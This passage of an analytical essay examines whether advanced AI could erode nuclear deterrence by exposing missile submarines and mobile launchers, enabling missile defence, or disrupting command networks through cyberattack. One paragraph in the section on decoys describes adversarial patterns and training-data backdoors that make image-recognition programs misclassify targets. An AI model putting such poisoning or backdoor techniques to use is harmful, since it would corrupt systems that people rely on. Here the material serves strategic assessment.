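Fearon thinks the gain would be much smaller. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has been unable to make it give them up. He argues that if America's enormous advantages in wealth and weapons give it so little power over North Korea, the extra advantages from AGI would not allow anyone to conquer China or the United States. There would then be no good reason for an intensive arms race or a preventive attack.

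His comparison is strongest on invasion. It is weaker on disputes outside a country's borders, where Goldstein and Salib expect an AI leader to win more often, and it would fail if AI could disarm a nuclear power. But a state that still has a secure arsenal has less to fear from losing the race and is more dangerous to attack, so preventive war is a poor choice for any government that shares Fearon's view.

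The danger is greatest if leaders believe that a rival's lead will be decisive, will come quickly and can still be stopped by sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires all three beliefs to be true, but a war could start even if they are false, as long as one government is convinced of them. Evidence that submarines and mobile launchers will stay hidden could therefore reduce the risk of both an attack on AI projects and a nuclear first strike, provided that the governments most afraid of losing the race find the evidence credible.

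## Can AI find missile submarines and mobile launchers?

A disarming strike depends above all on finding missile submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks AI could help a state with a long lead find nearly all of them, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani think too much doubt would remain. Published sonar research supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani on submarines, especially American ones. Mobile launchers are less secure because they are hard to find only after they leave their garrisons.

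### Why navies listen for submarines

Light and radar barely penetrate seawater. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study of submarine hunting in warming oceans, puts their reach at a few centimetres to about 100 metres. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands, so navies have relied mainly on sonar since the Second World War.

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It does not reveal the listener, but a single reading gives little more than the direction of the sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which also gives the distance. The submarine can usually detect the searcher first, because the pulse only has to reach the submarine to warn it, while the echo has to travel back to the searcher. A searcher in hostile waters therefore has to depend on passive sonar.

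Submarines have also become quieter. Stefanick (2025), a specialist in undersea warfare at the Brookings Institution, reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking. Stefanick notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

He also cites Chinese estimates of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. A large seabed array might detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometres away, depending on the conditions and the method. A ship-towed array might detect it from only 1 to 6 kilometres away. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly to make themselves harder to hear.

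### What AI can add to sonar

Sonar software must distinguish submarines from background noise. Suppose it makes a million such judgments a day for each of 100 sensors, and mistakes noise for a submarine once in every million. A navy looking for perhaps five submarines would get 100 false alarms a day. The navy could require stronger evidence before the software raises an alarm, but it would then miss the faintest targets. AI can ease this trade-off by recognising patterns that older programs overlook.

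Navies already use AI in this way. Breaking Defense (2024), a trade publication, described algorithms that piece together acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors. Stefanick finds that neural networks, the programs behind most recent AI, work best when engineers combine them with ocean physics and older signal-processing methods. Published versions still perform worse as the signal weakens, and nobody has comprehensively analysed how well they perform in changing seas.

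Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off Hainan, the island where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can make sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. A program trained on recordings from one place or season might therefore do badly in another.

AI can also combine data from different sensors. If two independent sensors each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, both would give one on the same check only once in a million. But if each detected a real submarine half the time, both would detect it only a quarter of the time. A program can avoid much of this loss by comparing the raw recordings before deciding whether anything is there. That requires sending far more data, which is difficult underwater.

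### Detecting, tracking and destroying

Detecting a submarine means establishing that one is there. Tracking it requires continuously estimating its position, and destroying it requires a weapon that can arrive before the estimate is out of date. Six hours after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,000 square kilometres. After a day, the circle would cover about 180,000 square kilometres.

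False alarms make tracking harder because software can join several of them into a convincing path for a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power. Better sound recognition could keep false alarms below that density.

During the Cold War, American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, avoided much of this difficulty by following Soviet missile submarines from port. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". His account is strong evidence that one navy can threaten another's whole submarine force without modern AI.

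The method required American submarines to be much quieter than Soviet ones and at least as fast. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. It also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

A navy that has not followed its targets from port must search for them. For a target that moves at random, the standard formula for the chance of finding it is:

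P = 1 − e^(−nwvt/A)

Here n is the number of hunters, w the width of the strip each one searches, v their speed, t the time and A the area.

Stefanick applies this kind of search to ten American attack submarines hunting five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. His assumptions make the task easier than it would be in a war. Each target stays in a known area of 600,000 square kilometres, two hunters search each area, and nobody interferes with them. The hunters travel at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres and have no false alarms.

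Even so, the hunters would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine, which would give them a 77 per cent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, their chance of finding all five would be about 10 per cent. They would also have to keep following the first submarine they found until they had found the last, since an early attack would warn the others.

By this formula, if AI doubled sonar's detection range, it would halve the search time, to about 90 days. To finish in a week, each hunter would have to detect its target from about 260 kilometres away, several times farther than the best Chinese estimate for a slow submarine in the Miyako Strait. American missile submarines patrol an area roughly ten times as large, so the same number of hunters with the original detection range would need about five years.

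### Sanchez's survey of the technologies

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Eli Sanchez, a nuclear engineer by training, examined the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose missile submarines. He concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement would be incremental. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

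Sanchez explained his reasons in an earlier talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. The table lists those reasons alongside the physical limits that Stefanick describes.

| Technology | Sanchez's finding | Limits according to Stefanick |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum sensors | They do not address what now limits detection | A submarine's magnetic field fades within about a kilometre, though some claim a range of 6 |
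| Advanced acoustic sensors | They do not address what now limits detection | Longer arrays help, but the sea distorts the sound that reaches them |
| Radar and other sensors in space | They need advances far beyond what looks plausible | Radar may show the wake of a fast, shallow submarine, but not reliably that of a slow, deep one |
| Lidar, which uses laser light | It needs advances far beyond what looks plausible | Clouds scatter the light and cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time |
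| AI applied to passive sonar | It offers a real but gradual improvement | It works less well as the signal weakens |

More sensitive instruments, such as quantum sensors, may not make submarines much easier to find. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so extending a sensor's range from 1 kilometre to 6 would require about 216 times the sensitivity, and extending it to 60 kilometres would require a further thousandfold increase. A sensor that sensitive would pick up many other disturbances too. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* also argues that quantum sensors will not make missile submarines vulnerable enough to threaten deterrence.

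The main weakness of Sanchez's finding about AI is that he based it on unclassified research. Navies keep their best recordings of enemy submarines secret, and a navy that had trained a much better program on them would not publish the result. But secret sensors would still be limited by how sound and magnetic fields fade in the sea, so a hidden breakthrough is more plausible in software. Stefanick also expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He studied how a hunt for them would work, so his agreement with Sanchez is more persuasive than if both men had only compared sensors.

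### How the same tools protect submarines

Better detection also helps the side that owns the missile submarines, because it can use the same equipment to find the hunters. Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines in "bastions", protected waters near home where aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can support them. An intruding attack submarine has to stay quiet, but the defenders can use active sonar freely. They can also power their sensors and connect them to shore by cable.

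In a bastion, intruders search for missile submarines while defenders search for the intruders. If the defenders' sensors find intruders at three times the rate at which intruders find missile submarines, the defenders have a 75 per cent chance of finding an intruder first. An intruder that has found a missile submarine is still at risk, because the submarine can lead it past a field of sensors. Stefanick argues that AI probably helps the defenders more, because fixed sensors near home can record the local background continuously and so provide better training data.

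Defenders can also create false targets. A Russian design bureau advertises Surrogat, an underwater drone with a range of about 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine and draw hunters away. Nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works. This kind of deception does not need advanced AI, since a loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine may be enough.

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, by contrast, argues that drone vessels are a growing threat to American missile submarines, and questions whether the navy should rely on staying ahead of them.

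Stefanick answers that a drone following a submarine would soon run out of energy, so other drones would have to take over, and they would need to be close enough to receive its signal. If drones could communicate over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. The submarine might also hear the signals.

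China is now testing drones about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres, compared with the 2,780 kilometres that Stefanick quotes for one advanced design. If the claim is true, energy may be less of an obstacle than he thought. However, his figure of 100,000 depends on how far the drones can communicate without being heard, and being able to travel farther does not change that.

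Ships and aircraft that guard a bastion cannot fight elsewhere, which gives Russia and China a reason to use more mines, drones and seabed sensors. The United States would face the same problem if it attacked. Ten attack submarines in Russian waters and ten in Chinese waters would be two-fifths of its attack submarine fleet, and it might need them at the same time to defend Taiwan or its own aircraft carriers.

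### Forecasts of transparent oceans

Some specialists expect submarines to become easy to detect much sooner. An article published by City St George's, University of London, in September 2025 suggested that by the 2030s the oceans might be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. The blog sindark reports that a panel at the Australian National University thought in 2020 that this was at least likely by the 2050s. The blog also quotes an American government review that found no credible near-term threat to missile submarines. According to a Hoover Institution publication, new sensors might transform submarine warfare in the late 2030s and 2040s, but the contest between hiding and finding submarines will probably continue for decades.

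These forecasts are less persuasive than the work of Sanchez and Stefanick where they assume that better sensors will make the ocean transparent. Radar can detect aircraft at long range because its signal travels well through air. To make submarines as visible, a navy would need either a signal that travels much better underwater than those it has now or an enormous number of sensors.

China is trying to build such a network. Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that its "Transparent Ocean" plan has five layers:

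- seabed sensors connected by cable
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- observation satellites
- an AI system, the "Deep Blue Brain", that combines the data

Much of this technology is still in research and prototyping. Horowitz thinks it unlikely that the oceans will become fully transparent, because communicating underwater is so difficult. But he sees a clear threat to American attack submarines near China, where distances are short and China can maintain the equipment. Keeping those submarines away would make China's own missile submarines safer without exposing American missile submarines in the open ocean. It would therefore help China in a war over Taiwan rather than in a disarming strike.

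Horowitz reports that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as already highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. This counts against Stefanick's optimism about China, though officers who want money for new equipment have a reason to stress the danger. Erickson (2025), summarising research by Ryan Martinson, reports that Chinese naval authors want equipment to disrupt American sensors in space, at sea and on the seabed. They reason that the whole system may fail if enough of its parts do. A network of many sensors is harder to fool than a single sensor, but it has more links to attack.

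The sea is changing in ways that generally favor submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* describes simulations of how sound would travel underwater in 2070–2099 compared with 1970–1999, based on changes in temperature and salinity. In most of the areas studied, sonar could detect submarines only at shorter distances in the later period.

| Area | Change in the difficulty of detection |
|---|---|
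| North Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | significantly harder |
| Greenland Sea | moderately harder |
| Atlantic near Tenerife | little change |
| Sea of Japan and Philippine Sea | moderately harder |
| South China Sea | no significant change |

British and French missile submarines may therefore benefit more than Chinese ones. The simulations cover only sound, and their projections are too far in the future to show whether submarines will be safe in the 2030s. Shipping noise is changing faster. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, its intensity has recently been rising about tenfold each decade.

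### How far a truck can go between looks

Unlike submarines, mobile launchers are not hidden by water, so satellites can photograph them or find them with radar. A radar satellite sends out pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, so it can work at night and through clouds. Some radars can also detect moving vehicles, because movement changes the frequency of the echo. But a satellite in low orbit can observe any one place for only minutes on each pass. The time until that satellite or another can observe the place again is called the revisit time.

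Suppose a launcher averages 60 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile takes 14 minutes to arrive. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) used that flight time for an American missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. The area where the launcher might be when the missile lands grows quickly with the age of the last sighting.

| Age of the last sighting at launch | Farthest the truck could go | Area it could reach |
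|---|---|---|
| none | 14 km | about 620 km² |
| 10 minutes | 24 km | about 1,800 km² |
| 1 hour | 74 km | about 17,000 km² |
| 6 hours | 374 km | about 440,000 km² |

These are upper limits, because trucks follow roads and roads bend. AI would help most by finding the launcher in satellite pictures faster. If analysts needed an hour to find it, a program that took one minute would reduce the area from about 17,000 square kilometres to about 700, though it would not make the satellites pass over more often.

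The program would also have to tell launchers from other vehicles. If it scanned a million heavy trucks and misidentified one in 1,000 as a launcher, it would flag 1,000 ordinary trucks alongside 100 real launchers. A second look would remove most of these errors if they were random, but a truck that resembled a launcher in one picture would probably resemble one in the next.

Li, a Chinese arms control specialist, examined the DF-31, a missile carried on a truck. He estimated that the launcher was about as large and heavy as Chinese road rules allowed, and inferred that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range so that the launcher could use ordinary roads. But the shorter range left China less territory in which to hide the launcher, because the missile could barely reach the continental United States and could not do so from deep inside China.

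Li found that the United States could destroy all of an assumed force of twenty DF-31s, even if they kept moving, as long as it knew where they were when it attacked. This is consistent with Geist and Lohn's conclusion that destroying a moving launcher takes many warheads, because the United States had many warheads and China had few launchers. If each launcher took ten warheads, destroying twenty would take 200, but destroying a hundred would take 1,000, more than half of what the United States had deployed in 2024. A country can therefore improve the chances that some of its launchers survive just by building more.

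Li doubted that a space radar system then under discussion in the United States could continuously track China's mobile launchers if China took fairly simple countermeasures. He concluded that neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

### What satellite tracking would cost

Thomas MacDonald tested the idea in more detail in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021). He simulated groups of radar satellites, estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and modelled attacks on a strong and a weaker opponent. He found that tracking would require 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system, so he thought it unlikely to upset strategic stability.

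Rockets have become cheaper since then, but this makes little difference to the cost. Suppose MacDonald's system cost $300 billion and each of its 50 satellites weighed 10 tonnes. At the current price of about $1,600 a kilogram that Pimpale quotes, launching them all would cost $800 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the total, and the rest would go on building and running the satellites.

Cheaper satellites would matter much more. If AI and mass production cut the whole cost tenfold, as Pimpale expects for military hardware by the mid-2030s, the system would cost about $30 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. MacDonald's cost argument is therefore likely to weaken, and his conclusion would then depend on the countermeasures.

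### Decoys, tunnels and deceived software

Pimpale expects a defender to build tunnels and decoys, which multiply the targets an attacker has to deal with. If a launcher and nine similar trucks enter a tunnel and leave by different exits, an attacker that had been following one vehicle now has to follow ten. If the defender hides 100 launchers among 900 convincing decoys, the attacker has to either tell them apart or strike ten times as many targets.

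Radar satellites can also be jammed. A defender can drown the echoes in noise or send back signals that create false objects in the image. Stefanick warns that creating false objects is technically difficult because the defender has to know exactly where the satellite is. Russia and China both track satellites, but a group of 50 or more would be harder to deceive than a few.

Researchers have designed patterns that cause image-recognition software to overlook an object or mistake it for something else, although a person would still recognise it. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He 2026) draws on experiments that used such patterns against programs that analyse aerial pictures. It also cites work on "backdoors", which an enemy creates by tampering with the pictures used to train a program. The program then works normally until it meets a signal the enemy has chosen.

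A painted pattern that fools one program may fail against another, and the defender would not know which program the attacker had. Radar does not detect paint the way a camera does, so an attacker that used both would be harder to deceive. Such tricks are most useful for adding to the attacker's doubt. A state that had to protect one particular missile would do much better with a tunnel.

### American, Russian and Chinese forces, in peacetime and on alert

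Submarines are hardest to find where they have the most deep water. Cote (2019) wrote that, to some degree, "undersea geography is destiny". The United States has direct access to two oceans, but Russian and Chinese submarines have to pass close to American allies to leave their home waters. Finland's entry into NATO has put some of Russia's most sensitive submarine bases within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory.

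| Country | Surprise attack in peacetime | Forces on alert |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Submarines in port are exposed, while those at sea are extremely hard to find | More submarines are at sea; there are no mobile launchers to track |
| Russia | A hunter might follow the few submarines at sea from port; most launchers are in garrisons | Submarines are in protected bastions and launchers are on the roads |
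| China | A hunter might follow the few submarines at sea from port; launchers are in garrisons and most warheads are in storage | Submarines are in protected bastions; launchers are dispersed, but how far depends on their missiles' range |

China's missile submarines are the least certain case. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that they were noisier than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while a Chinese source had compared them with American Los Angeles-class boats. Newer versions are probably quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began, so he wanted American submarines to follow every one as soon as it left port.

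Stefanick's figure of 180 days applies to a search that begins after the missile submarines have gone to sea. It is much less reassuring if an attacker started following them in peacetime. Russia and China can respond by checking for pursuers outside their ports, and each side's success would depend on equipment and practices that it keeps secret.

MacDonald's satellites would likewise matter only after the mobile launchers left their garrisons. Russia and China could avoid being caught there by always keeping some launchers on the move, but this would wear out the vehicles, cost more money and increase the risk of accidents. If they wait for a crisis to move them, their rivals may not be able to tell whether the launchers are leaving to survive an attack or to begin one.

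## Can missile defence or cyberattack stop retaliation?

An attacker that finds most of a rival's submarines and launchers still has to deal with the rest. It could try to shoot down their missiles or stop the order to fire from reaching them. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, so missing one submarine would severely test any defence.

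### Three chances to hit a missile

A defender can attack a long-range missile in three phases of its flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes what is required to attack it in each phase.

In the boost phase, while its rocket is still burning, a missile is easy to see and still carries all its warheads. But the rocket burns for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be launched from nearby. A hit may also destroy the rocket but leave the warhead intact, so that it falls short of its target and lands on someone else's territory.

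In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space. This phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the United States. During it, a few bases can defend a whole country and may have time for more than one shot. But there is almost no air to slow objects down, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many balloons as decoys and hide the real warhead inside a similar one.

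The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, but an interceptor can protect only a small area around its base.

### What 44 interceptors can do

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors to stop long-range missiles in midcourse, 40 in Alaska and four in California. They hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, hence the often quoted success rate of 55 per cent.

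If each interceptor has a 45 per cent chance of missing, independently of the others, four fired at one warhead will all miss about 4 per cent of the time (0.45⁴). Against ten warheads, firing four at each would use 40 of the defence's 44 interceptors, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through would be about one in three (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Against 100 warheads, the defence could fire four interceptors at only 11, leaving 89 unopposed. If it fired one at each of 44 warheads instead, it would stop about 24 and let about 76 through.

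Twenty tests are too few to establish the success rate. Eleven hits are statistically compatible with a true rate between about 32 and 77 per cent. With four shots at each of ten warheads, the chance that at least one warhead gets through could therefore be anything from 3 to 91 per cent.

The tests were also easier than a war would be. According to the American Physical Society, only two used targets of intercontinental range, and none involved several missiles at once. Testers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. In a real attack, one warhead with nine convincing decoys would use up as many interceptors as ten warheads. Firing more interceptors would help much less if they all shared a design fault or if none could tell the warhead from a decoy.

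The Pentagon's testing office takes a more favourable view. It says the system, with all its sensors working, has shown that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the harsher conclusion of an earlier edition of the physicists' study. Neither position implies that the system could stop a submarine's full salvo. The Pentagon plans to add 21 new interceptors from about 2028, each able to release several devices that home in on separate targets.

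Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* says this is not evidence that a defence against intercontinental missiles would work. Those missiles fly much faster and can carry decoys through space.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has set a smaller first goal for 2028, which is to connect and improve existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, or a "decapitation" strike on American leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that a second stage, planned for 2035, would add new sensors and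 directed-energy weapons.

The first stage aims to keep American leaders alive long enough to order retaliation, so it would do more to protect American retaliation than to block another country's. Rivals may still worry, because a defence against a small attack might also work against the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system broadly matching Trump's order. The two estimates cover different things, because the budget office costed "one illustrative approach" (quoted in PBS, 2026). Even the more expensive system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, the budget office found (Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2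 trillion over 20 years*, 2026).

Satellites that carry interceptors, which no country has yet deployed, account for more than $700 billion of the larger estimate. The US Space Force hired 12 companies in April 2026 to develop prototypes for $3.2 billion, but Guetlein has said he will abandon the idea if it proves too expensive. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, which relays a Bloomberg report, reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have questioned the programme's cost and purpose. Guetlein has also warned that the whole effort would probably end without more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

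### Why most of the satellites are in the wrong place

Interceptors in orbit could reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China during the boost phase, which interceptors on ships or at ground bases cannot do. But a satellite in low orbit passes over a missile field quickly, so a defender needs a great many satellites to keep a few within reach.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how many, using a model from 1990 that amounts to this formula:

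N = m × 4R² sin L / (v(b − r) + p)²

Here m is the number of missiles launched together, R is the radius of the Earth, and L is the highest latitude the system must cover. The interceptor flies at speed v, b is the time from launch until it is too late to intercept, r is the delay before the interceptor fires, and p is the radius of the launch area.

China's densest silo field has 110 silos within about 25 kilometres of its centre. Its missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds. An interceptor launched from a satellite 30 seconds after the missile, flying at 4 kilometres a second, can travel 640 kilometres before the missile burns out. At any moment only about one satellite in 250 is close enough, so sending one interceptor at each of the 110 missiles would take more than 27,000 satellites.

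| Missiles launched together | Time available | Satellites needed | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean, of a hypothetical fast-burning type | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 Chinese, from silos | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmats, from silos | 345 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

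The Russian case looks cheap only because Lair and colleagues allowed 100 seconds for interception after the rocket stops burning, by which time most of the warheads may have separated. All three estimates favour the defender, because they assume that interceptors reach full speed at once, never miss and cost only $1.3 million each to make. Sending two at each missile would double the numbers.

### What AI could improve

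AI could shorten the delay before an interceptor fires. Cutting that delay from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of satellites needed against the Chinese silo field from about 33,000 to 23,000. But 15 seconds leaves no time for a person to decide, and Lair and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch.

AI could also make interceptors cheaper. Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million. Its silo costs another $21 million, and he expects that to fall much less, because most of the money goes on manual labour and materials. If the silo still cost $21 million, an interceptor with its own silo would cost about $24 million instead of $91 million, and less if several interceptors shared a silo.

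If interceptors cost $24 million each, a defender could afford to fire nine at every warhead from a submarine carrying 100, using 900 interceptors at a total cost of about $22 billion. Assuming each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success and failures were independent, the chance that at least one warhead got through would be about 7 per cent. But if nine convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, the same protection would take 9,000 interceptors and cost $216 billion. The value of cheap interceptors therefore depends heavily on whether the defence can tell decoys from warheads.

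Software can help tell warheads from decoys by combining radar and infrared readings to find differences that people would miss. But it needs data on enemy decoys, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals could hide their decoys or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data. If a balloon with a warhead inside gives the same readings as an empty one, better analysis of those readings will not tell them apart.

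A different kind of measurement might distinguish warheads from decoys. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light balloon slightly off course but leave a heavy warhead almost unaffected. This is his most promising answer to decoys, because the attacker's disguise does not control how far the pulse moves an object. No country has deployed such a system, and it would have to find and hit every object in time.

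### Could 100,000 interceptors in orbit be enough?

Pimpale proposes 100,000 satellites to intercept the missiles of a submarine that a first strike missed. He assumes that each missile requires 10,000 satellites, so the system could stop only ten of the 16 missiles that a Russian submarine might fire. His estimate is probably too pessimistic. The American Physical Society calculates that stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds, would take 3,600 satellites if commanders had 30 seconds to decide. At that rate, 100,000 satellites could stop about 28 missiles.

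Pimpale's estimate of $20 billion is harder to accept. It works out at $200,000 for each satellite in orbit, whereas Lair and colleagues' figures come to about $4.3 million each, or $430 billion in total. His starting price comes from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American design whose interceptor weighed about 45 kilograms rather than the tonne he assumes, so it may be far too low. His weight is reasonable, because a complete satellite with an interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres a second would probably weigh about 715 kilograms.

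Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the owner would have to replace 20,000 a year, nearly twice the number of Starlink internet satellites now in orbit. This would cost $4 billion a year at Pimpale's price and about $86 billion at Lair and colleagues' price. In either case, the owner would need enough factories and rockets to build and launch the replacements.

Supporters of missile defence are more hopeful. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) calls space-based interceptors a once-abandoned idea that may now be viable, and treats a comprehensive defence as a matter of choice rather than feasibility. Cheaper rockets do remove one old objection, but a rival can still respond for less than the defence costs.

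The cheapest lasting response may be to build missiles that burn their fuel faster. Lair and colleagues cite old estimates that a solid-fuel missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were 5 per cent heavier, or in 60 seconds if it carried up to 20 per cent less payload. By their formula, 100,000 satellites covering the whole Earth could intercept about 250 missiles launched from one place if the missiles burned for 190 seconds, but only 48 if they burned for 100 seconds and 9 if they burned for 60. A submarine carrying 16 of the 60-second missiles could therefore overwhelm the system. Building such missiles doesn't require advanced AI, although designing and deploying them would take years.

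Building more missiles also costs less than stopping them. For each missile added to the Chinese silo field, the defender would need about 250 more satellites. Even at Pimpale's price, those satellites would cost $50 million, while the American Physical Society puts the cost of a missile at about $20 million. The defender could avoid this expense by destroying the silos before they fired, but then the shield would depend on the success of that first strike.

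A rival could also attack the satellites. Lair and colleagues quote a 1990 study that found small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles for about a fortieth of what the Pebbles cost, though the weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably more expensive. Pimpale answers that a country just hit by a first strike would have few such weapons left and might struggle to coordinate them. That is reasonable for the hours after an attack, but a rival could also attack the satellites during the years it takes to deploy them, when it would still have all its weapons.

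Finally, some nuclear weapons never pass through space. Winter-Levy mentions underwater drones and devices smuggled into the target country in advance. Pimpale thinks sonar near coastal cities could find a drone such as Russia's Poseidon, but his satellites would not help against it.

Pimpale's shield is therefore plausible against one surviving submarine with today's missiles, if AI and mass production cut costs about twentyfold. But he thinks the shield would take about several years to build, and it is much less plausible against a country that has had that long to prepare. The American Physical Society points out that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately.

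### Cutting leaders off from their forces

An attacker that could block every order to fire would not need to intercept any missiles. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command network, and the hardest to assess, because both the weaknesses and the defences are secret.

The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, radio links and command posts on land and in the air. They use different frequencies and software, and some may not be digital at all. Keeping them separate makes it harder for a failure in one to spread to the rest. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

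Suppose five separate channels can each carry an order, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking any one of them. The chance of blocking all five is about 59 per cent. If the channels shared a hidden vulnerability, that chance could be as high as 90 per cent.

The attacker must also keep the communication channels blocked. An hour's delay may give it enough time to destroy missiles in silos, but a submarine crew at sea could receive the order a day later and still retaliate.

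Some countries have prepared for losing all contact with their nuclear forces. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. Russia's Perimeter system served a similar purpose. Under such arrangements, prolonged silence can lead to a launch, so an attack that cut off all communication might cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

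Verifying in advance that a cyberattack will shut down a network may be harder than shutting it down. As Winter-Levy notes, an attacker that cannot rehearse on the real network has to use a replica, and the replica can be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. AI might find faults in the replica faster, but it cannot reveal a backup that the attacker does not know about. The owner can also use AI to find and repair faults, and one repair could spoil the plan without the attacker knowing. Cyberattack is therefore more credible as a way to gain time for other weapons than to prevent retaliation by itself.

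### Why a suspected intrusion is dangerous

A cyber intrusion can cause a crisis even if it disables nothing. Officials who discover an intruder in their command network may be unable to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing for a first strike. The intruder's government could not settle the question by saying it wanted only information, because it would say the same if it were planning an attack.

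The discovery would also make officers doubt systems that still worked. If a warning screen showed no missiles, they might wonder whether someone had altered the display. They would usually settle such a doubt by checking other sensors, but this would reassure them less if they feared that the intruder had reached those too. If AI makes intrusions more common, or old ones easier to detect, governments may face this problem more often even if nobody intends to attack.

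A government that fears losing contact with its forces could also delegate launch authority in advance. This would make a shutdown less useful to an attacker but a mistaken launch more likely.

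## Does AI favour attack over defence in conventional and cyber war?

A crisis between nuclear powers would probably begin with a conventional or cyber attack. If AI made such attacks easy, a state could no longer deter them by showing that its defences would hold, so it would have to rely on nuclear threats sooner. A country that was losing quickly might also consider using nuclear weapons to stop the war. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, both dangers would shrink.

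The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study done with the office of NATO's chief scientist, concludes that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that the target, damage and casualties matter more. On this view, AI makes nuclear use more likely only if it changes what attacks achieve or increases the risk of misjudgement.

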